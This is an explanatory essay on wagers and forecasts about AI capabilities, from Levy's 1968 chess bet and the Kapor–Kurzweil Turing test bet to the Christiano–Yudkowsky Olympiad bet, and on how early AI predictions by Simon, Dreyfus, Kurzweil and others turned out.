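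Accounts differ on the terms and final stake of Levy's bet. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*, he bet that no program would beat him "in a tournament match". According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he bet only that no chess computer would beat him. The stake grew to £1,000 according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*, and to £1,250 according to the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap.

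The word "match" mattered in Levy's bet. He won three short challenge matches in the years before the deadline, then beat the strongest program of the day 3.5–1.5 in Toronto in August 1978. But he lost one game in Toronto, so if the bet had been that no program would beat him in a single game, McCarthy and his partners would have had a good claim to the money.

Levy was therefore right about 1978. In 1989 the chess computer Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match, so computers had needed twenty-one years rather than McCarthy's ten. A correct prediction that computers will lack an ability at a deadline shows only that the ability did not arrive in time. Levy would have won the same bet if computers had needed another century, so his win did not indicate that one would beat him eleven years later.

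Levy's longer forecasts show the danger of reading more into it. In a passage from 1973 that PaperBackSwap reproduces, he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right by about a year. He also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Levy had based his view on the lack of conceptual progress in computer chess over two decades. The machines that proved him wrong didn't need such progress because they relied heavily on examining far more positions per second.

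### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges chat by text with hidden people and a hidden machine and try to identify the machine. The $20,000 stake in Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

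Turing left most details open, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) supplies them. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

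Because of the second condition, even a computer that imitated a person perfectly could fail almost half the time. If the judges could only rank the candidates at random, the computer's median rank would be high enough 56% of the time. If each judge labels the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, a computer that meets the second condition always meets the first as well, so its chance of passing is also 56%.

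A full session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitation has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor (or their representatives) and a third member with a "middle ground" position would have to choose between these readings. One participant in the discussion of *AGI When?*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, suspected that the committee might want more data than the votes of three judges.

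Another clause requires that the judges and human candidates not have had their intelligence enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". It was presumably meant to exclude cyborgs or prevent cheating during the test, but a literal reading in 2029 could exclude anyone who uses a chatbot at work.

Other parts of the terms have worked well. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, so Kapor can't win just because nobody ran a test. They also define the deadline as the end of 2029, which "by 2029" alone would have left unclear. The terms also held up against a false claim of success in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot concluded that Kurzweil had been right. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports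 that Kurzweil, who stood to gain, found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Later claims are much less dubious. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first released their results in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with one person and one AI model at the same time, then had to pick the person.

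| System | Instructions | Length of chat | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a shy, internet-savvy young person | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character to play | 5 minutes | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Play the same character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Play the same character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-5 | Play the same character | 15 minutes | 59% |
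| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 5 minutes | 23% |

These results do not settle the bet. The judges were students and paid online volunteers, and they had between a twenty-fourth and an eighth of the time the bet's judges will have with each candidate. Skilled questioning can expose a machine quickly. In a comment on *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a reader who tried the online version of the test said he asked, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The AI answered eight, and repeated it when he asked if it was sure. The person correctly answered nine.

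The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, also objects to the coaching. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he treats the instructed character's success as evidence that tricks still matter. The objection is weaker against the bet, because its rules let every candidate invent a life story. Longer chats did not obviously help the judges, since LLaMa-3.1 did as well in fifteen minutes as in five. It is unknown whether that would hold over two hours with judges chosen for the purpose.

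The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030, and in October 2025 they put the chance at 85%. A month later, two Manifold markets on the same event stood at 52% and 55%, according to figures listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. These forecasts come from different crowds and depend on more than what AI will be able to do. Some of the gap may reflect doubts about whether the committee will organise the test and how strictly it will judge.

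### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance, and they looked for a concrete question on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the question they chose, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. The developers had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to work under the "time controls etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI researchers.

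Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money, measured in bits, a unit from information theory. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%. If AI won, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs are unequal because an unlikely event provides more evidence when it happens than when it doesn't. Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

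In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google's model scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for gold. One commenter under the original post thought at first OpenAI's announcement did not yet satisfy the bet. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

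The bet was settled without a dispute partly because the loser did not quibble over the wording. The Grand Challenge required proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, whereas the two models wrote theirs in ordinary prose. It also required developers to publish their code before the contest. Yudkowsky had rejected that second condition in advance because he was forecasting technical capability, but "etc." left it unclear whether the first applied, and a less generous opponent could have contested the result on that point.

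Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. To avoid arguments, he defined "hardest" as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it meant problem 3. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof system solved problem 6, which had defeated almost all the contestants. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof had not solved. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, which neither model solved. The event Christiano thought unlikely therefore did not happen in any of the four years, although in 2024 this was because of his rule.

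#### How informative was the gold medal?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about progress, because the 2025 problems were an unusual mix. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Most years have two hard problems. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

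A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. A result somewhere between 25 and 50 was therefore consistent with both slow and fairly rapid progress. With a typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, or they might have solved a moderately hard problem, which would have been much better evidence of a new ability.

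Christiano had anticipated this. In the comments under his post, he wrote that AI would have four attempts and that one of the four contests might well be easy for machines. This possibility accounted for most of his estimate for gold. He mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, but he found no clean way to write that down.

Even so, Epoch AI's argument weakens the bet less than it may seem to, because it concerns what people learned in July 2025 that they had not known in June. Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting on what would happen between 2021 and 2025, so if AI could already solve such problems before the contest, that supports Yudkowsky's side. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the models became more reliable, since each was allowed only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

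Yudkowsky won because he gave the gold medal a higher probability than Christiano did, but both men had thought it unlikely, as had participants in forecasting tournaments. Yudkowsky's 16% gives a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gives 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

### Metaculus on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus asks when somebody will first announce a "weakly general" AI system. Its forecasters' median date moved from April 2027 to August 2028 while AI systems were improving quickly. The question's criteria may explain the later date, though growing pessimism could too. A single system has to pass four tests, and it must be unified enough to explain its own answers or describe what it is doing in a game.

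| Test | Pass mark | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots | The contest stopped after 2019, and nobody had won silver |
| Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | 90% on a robust version, such as the WinoGrande dataset | Language models have reached this level, and developers seldom report it now |
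| SAT, the US college entrance exam | 75th percentile in mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, but it is hard to show that a model trained on much of the web has seen so few exams |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Learn from the screen to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have finished the game after far more practice, but developers rarely test general models on it |

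The question dates from before ChatGPT. It combines a chatbot contest, a language puzzle, an exam and a video game, which seemed natural when researchers were actively working on each. Now the chatbot contest has no organiser and the language puzzle is too easy to be interesting. The exam's limit on training data fits a way of building AI that developers have largely abandoned, so a company that could pass all four tests would gain little by proving it.

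The median also moves as time passes. A clearer example of this is another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* In February 2025 its forecasters gave a 25% chance by May 2026, 50% by December 2028 and 75% by August 2033. If May 2026 arrives without a pass and nobody changes their mind about anything else, the early 25% is gone, and the new median is the date by which half of the remaining 75% has accumulated. On the old forecast that is the 62.5% point, halfway between 50% and 75%, which falls around the end of 2030. This is about two years later than the old median, although nobody has become more pessimistic about AI.

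The actual median on the question that Metaculus opened in July 2022 moved by less. By October 2025 it was 10 May 2029, five months later than it had been eight months earlier. This question includes no Atari game or exam, so outdated components can't be the whole reason such dates slip. But both questions require somebody to organise a demanding Turing test, and AI companies have little reason to pay for one.

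There is also some direct evidence against general pessimism. In September and October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a steady 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, according to figures listed beside Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). But because that deadline is distant, an expected delay of a year or two would barely change the forecast.

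The sixteen-month slip on weakly general AI is therefore about what one would expect from the passage of time and from tests that nobody is eager to run. Some forecasters may also have become more doubtful about AI, but we can't tell from the median how many. Questions whose tests developers still run are a better guide to whether opinion about AI has changed.

### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks by the end of 2027

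On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it does not.

A panel of judges that both men accept will decide, and its members may consult anyone and take months. They must judge whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. That removes one weakness of the Metaculus question, but the judges will sometimes have to estimate what an AI would have done.

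The panel has not ruled on anything yet, and the published evidence covers some tasks much better than others. On programming, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported in early 2026 that AI agents had written, though "not perfectly", a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. On factual writing, Marcus (2026) said in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that machines still struggle not to make things up. The ten tasks stand roughly as follows.

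| Task | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including jokes, motives and plot twists | Probably within reach, but a fair test needs a film that nobody has yet discussed online |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably within reach |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries without obvious inventions | Disputed, because Marcus regards invention as an unsolved problem |
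| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close on puzzle games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, less clear on long commercial games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Disputed, for the same reason as obituaries |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Size achieved, "bug-free" and "reliably" not established |
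| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Open, and a matter of literary judgement |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Open, and a matter of judgement |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Open, and dependent on how much people contributed |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Plausible, but the amended terms require success on 20 papers out of 20 |

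Brundage needs AI to manage eight of the ten tasks, and three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Even if AI manages the other seven, he still needs one of those three. The bet may therefore depend on whether a few judges consider a screenplay good enough, even if everyone agrees about the code and the legal briefs. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

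The two men have already had to adjust the wording. They clarified the length and quality of the obituaries, and they narrowed the mathematical task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The new version limits the extra reading a proof may require, but the number of pages is still "TBA". They had excluded robotics from the start, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to it.

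The odds are less informative than they look. Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 normally needs to be at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000 = 0.91). But both men also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case, and the result determines only who chooses the charity. The pledge removes most of the financial penalty for overconfidence. Marcus's acceptance is even weaker evidence of what he believes, and the two men explicitly warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

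### What wagers can show, and where they fall short

A bet is valuable mainly because the person who benefits from one reading of the terms has agreed to be bound by them. When Christiano conceded, readers didn't have to decide whether a gold medal in 2025 met a standard from 2021. When Kurzweil declined to claim that a weak chatbot had won him his bet, that was better evidence about the chatbot than any outsider's opinion.

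But people choose which bets to accept. Marcus has twice offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's predictions and received no reply. Forecasts that people won't bet on never enter the record of settled bets, and neither do disputes for which nobody can find suitable terms. Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to test their views on how suddenly AI would transform the world. They settled for betting on a mathematics contest, in a field Christiano had never worked in, because that was the disagreement they could define precisely. Christiano warned in advance that it had little bearing on several of their deeper differences.

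Some bets show more than others about what the bettors believe. According to Long Bets, its wagers always have even odds and no partial wins, because a plain win or loss encourages clear terms. But even odds show only which side of 50% a bettor is on. Kapor could have been 55% or 99% sure in 2002, and the result won't show which. The Olympiad bet had no money behind it, but it is more useful in this respect because both men stated their probabilities.

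There are also far too few bets to measure anyone's skill. Suppose that Christiano and Yudkowsky made many similar bets, with Christiano always at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, and that the true chance was 16% every time. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favor on 16% of the questions and lose about 0.13 bits on the rest, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 that he was the better forecaster correspond to about 4.3 bits, so he would need nearly ninety independent bets. Real bets on AI aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast year can decide several at once.

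Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, bet on slow AI progress, with terms that ranged from AI benchmarks to a robot that could wash and put away dishes. In the discussion of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that they would very probably lose unless "something weird" happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. The main reason he gave was that he had overestimated how long AI would take.

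## Predictions about AI since 1957 and how they turned out

Few people who predict what AI will do bet on it. Most predictions appear in lectures, articles and interviews, where no opponent insists on clear terms, and other people judge them decades later. The famous failures date mostly from the field's early years, and critics cite them as proof that AI researchers promise too much. Many of those predictions did fail, but some were milder than later accounts suggest, and some sceptics have been just as wrong.

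### Herbert Simon's deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he wrote with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. In it he made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
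| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | No agreed verdict |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs | Some theories did, but not most |

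The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. Computers took forty years instead of ten. In 1968, just after Simon's deadline, David Levy was confident enough to bet half a year's income against them.

The theorem prediction failed too. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw already had a program that found proofs, and Simon presumably expected such programs to move on to important new results. Even the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture only partly fits his wording, because the program proved a theorem that mathematicians had formulated long before, rather than discovering one itself.

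Depending on how strict the critic was, the prediction about music could have been judged fulfilled almost at once or not for decades. In 1957 the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in the style of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

The psychology prediction shows why exact wording matters. Conversable Economist ends it at "qualitative statements", omitting the words that tie those statements to computer programs. Nearly any psychological theory would fulfil this shortened version.

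*citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange about the lecture, written a year after Deep Blue's victory. In it, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He didn't elaborate. Much of what he described had happened by 1998, but defending the predictions on that basis ignores their ten-year deadline, which anyone making plans in 1957 would have relied on.

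His most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. People often date it to 1965 instead.

In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at every job, because it is still efficient for people to do the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest. So the passage qualifies Simon's forecast about employment, but not his claim about what machines would be technologically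 able to do. That claim failed by a wide margin, whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

A much later prediction shows the same gap between ability and employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

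This was wrong as career advice, because doctors who ignored it and began their training in 2016 qualified into a field that was short of staff. It was wrong as a forecast about the whole job too, because radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss findings with other doctors.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He admitted that he was wrong about the timing, but not about the direction. The five-year version of his prediction failed even if it covered only image analysis. By 2021 some systems matched radiologists at finding particular conditions on particular kinds of scan, but no system could read the full range of images that radiologists read. The ten-year version runs to the end of 2026 and will be hard to judge, because Hinton didn't specify which images he meant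 or whether AI had to beat an average radiologist or the best.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

Half a century earlier, Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had published an AI forecast with much clearer terms. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The method is meant to stop forceful speakers from swaying a group. Eighty-two people took part, 42 of them RAND staff or consultants. They were divided into six panels, each of which answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

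The automation panel had to predict the date of the "availability of a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". "Comprehends" could have started a philosophical argument, so Gordon and Helmer defined it as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, whether or not the machine really understood them.

Each expert gave the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer plotted the panel's median on a chart without printing the year. The chart lists events in order of median date, with the IQ machine somewhere between automated management decisions, at 1979, and a direct link between brain and computer, at 2010. Their written summary includes "high-IQ machines" in the world of 2000 but not in the world of 1984, so the median probably falls between 1984 and 2000.

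That prediction was too early by more than twenty years. No machine in 2000 could take an ordinary IQ test as printed, with its mix of English and diagrams. Language models that can also read images made this possible only in the 2020s. It is harder to say when a model's ability first justified a score above 150. Only about one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, so test designers have few people on whom to calibrate the top scores. A model may also have seen the questions during training.

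The panel also got the order of events wrong, expecting robots to be widely used for refuse collection, household chores and sewer inspection before the IQ machine arrived. Written tests turned out to be far easier for computers than working in untidy rooms. Simon's 1960 forecast was better on this point, since he expected people to keep their advantage on rough ground.

The study also suggests that a forecast can depend heavily on its wording. The science panel's first median date for the widespread use of drugs to control personality was 2050. Gordon and Helmer suspected that panelists had understood the item differently, so they clarified it twice. The median fell to 2000 and then to 1983. Some of that 67-year shift may have come from seeing other experts' answers, or from changes in who replied, rather than from the rewording.

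### Sceptics from Dreyfus to Narayanan and Kapoor

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote his attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for RAND in 1965, two years before Simon's chess deadline. He observed that chess programs could not yet play even at amateur level. AI researchers took this as a prediction that computers would never play well, and they were delighted when Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus in 1967. Dreyfus protested that he had described only the programs of the day.

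Dreyfus was right about that one remark, since a report on existing programs is not a forecast. But his paper also made predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes him as writing that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would have to consider "non-digital automata" in the long run. Dreyfus later denied ever having called AI's goals impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge him by the original text, which strongly suggests that progress would soon hit a limit.

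Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more kindly, suggesting that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely right, and for good reasons. He saw that those methods would struggle with ambiguous language, context and the unconscious way people recognise objects. If he meant digital computers of any kind, he was wrong about chess, as Deep Blue's 1997 victory showed. He set no date, so nobody can score him on timing.

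It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus deserved a hearing. He had no background in computing. His opponents included the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and some of them had built working machines. The conference proposal had suggested that ten people could make "a significant advance" on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues judge that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable forecasters than Dreyfus. Muehlhauser, who found Dreyfus's paper impressive in hindsight, isn't sure it would have persuaded him at the time.

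Specialists can also be too sceptical about progress in their own subject. In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. He guessed ten years, adding that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 22 months later. The astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* after Deep Blue's victory in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to win at Go, but it took nineteen.

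These errors are proportionally at least as large as Simon's. Computer chess took four times as long as he predicted, while Go took less than a fifth of the time Coulom and Hut suggested.

#### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought humans were already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

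The second prediction was soon put to a hard test. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both groups are trained humans, and a nearly threefold advantage is meaningful.

The remaining clause is about self-interest. Donors give up money, but many are glad to support a good cause, and most wouldn't say they had acted against their interests. So the study refutes the short version of the prediction that people are likely to remember, that AI won't out-persuade trained people, but not the version Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. To test that version cleanly, researchers would have to talk people into choices that are bad for them, which few ethics committees would approve.

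In early 2026, the evidence on forecasting still favoured the sceptics. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters led overall in ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between them and AI systems. On questions taken from prediction markets, the best AI system's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs (0.59 against 0.40). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

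However, the contest only partly tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data, on which AI benefits from more information. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. New systems enter every two weeks, so one could pass the human score by luck. The median superforecaster in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to pass the human score by 2028, but several respondents doubted that this would mean much.

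In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor were on track to be wrong about the next decade. But Ren and Khoja compare AI with people who work without AI assistance, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind particularly teams of people, perhaps with simple automated tools. If AI beat individual forecasters but lost to such teams, both pairs could claim to have been right.

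### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous cases can't show how AI predictions perform in general, because people choose them for being striking. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) instead draws on a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

To compare the dates, Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the author gave a 50% chance. If an author gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human level, Armstrong used that year unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or an end date.

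The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

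They also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but the data did not support it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's likely death.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether each forecaster was an expert. As far as she could tell, Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how the forecaster had reached the date. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a careful model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted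 the correction, but only after repeating the finding in their 2014 article.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the author's field.

| Author's field | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

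The groups differ a lot, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show that expertise makes people optimistic, because people who already expect human-level AI within twenty years may be more likely to enter the field than people who expect it in 2150.

The clustering remains after the correction, but it is much weaker among mainstream AI researchers. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to attract funding and far enough away to avoid embarrassment. But a forecaster could also repeat "twenty years" for decades without any bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it fails to arrive in the next twenty years is then 0.966²⁰, or 50%, so the median date is always twenty years away. However, the same yearly estimate implies only a 12.5% chance of still waiting after sixty years, so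 a long wait should gradually have lowered the estimate.

The British mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his AI forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-led science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted wait grew from twenty years in 1959 to twenty-four in 1970, though the events he was predicting were not exactly the same.

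### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, whose bet on the Turing test runs until 2029, is unusual in having published enough dated predictions to grade. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could, in random order, counting a statement as true if it had happened by 2011. The volunteers' verdicts differ greatly from those of two reviews that Kurzweil commissioned.

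| Graders | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A review that Kurzweil commissioned | 108 predictions | 94% correct |
| Another review that he commissioned | 147 predictions | 86% correct |
| Nine volunteers | 531 judgements on 172 statements | 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false, 11% impossible to classify |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | The same book's predictions | 41% false, 16% weakly false |

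The accuracy figure from the nine volunteers is usually reported as 42%, which counts both "true" and "weakly true" judgements. Excluding the judgements that the volunteers couldn't classify raises it to 48%, and counting only "true" lowers it to 27%. The same set of judgements can therefore support a figure anywhere from about a quarter to about a half, depending on the counting rule.

The score also depends on how graders divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote in one sentence that unused computing power on the internet was "being harvested", creating virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of the human brain. Projects that borrowed volunteers' idle computers did exist in 2009, but whether any of them matched a brain depends on whose estimate of the brain's capacity one accepts. A grader could score the sentence as one failure, or as one success and one open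 question.

Armstrong and colleagues consider Kurzweil's 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They trust his method of extending exponential trends in computing more than his judgement, since his reviews of his own work suggest that he learns little from his errors. Nobody graded a comparable list from 1999 by an ordinary engineer, so we can't tell whether 42% reflects foresight or predictions that any well-informed person would have got right.

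### What vague wording and selective memory do to the record

Kurzweil and Simon could both claim success because nobody had written down in advance what would count as failure. Critics can also exploit vague terms. Anyone who wants to show that AI researchers are foolish can quote Simon's twenty-year prediction and leave out his remarks on comparative advantage, or present Dreyfus's description of chess programs as a prediction.

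Forecasters who give definite dates may still disagree about what event they are predicting. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares how two researchers interpreted an interviewer's question about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a system that processes information on the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when machines could do about 80% of human jobs. A brief survey would have averaged their dates even though they referred to different events.

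Many predictions cannot be checked against a deadline. Of the 257 in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 162 gave no usable date for human-level AI. Simon's most ambitious claim in 1957 also lacked a date. He said only that machines would, "in a visible future", handle the whole range of problems that human minds had tackled.

Some recent forecasters state their predictions more precisely. Ren and Khoja attach a probability, a date and often a page of terms to each of theirs. They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI would succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. By mid-2026, METR had measured at least sixteen hours for one model, so that prediction came true early. Other predictions on their list still depend on taste, such as one about a film script "more or less comparable" to that of a big studio production.

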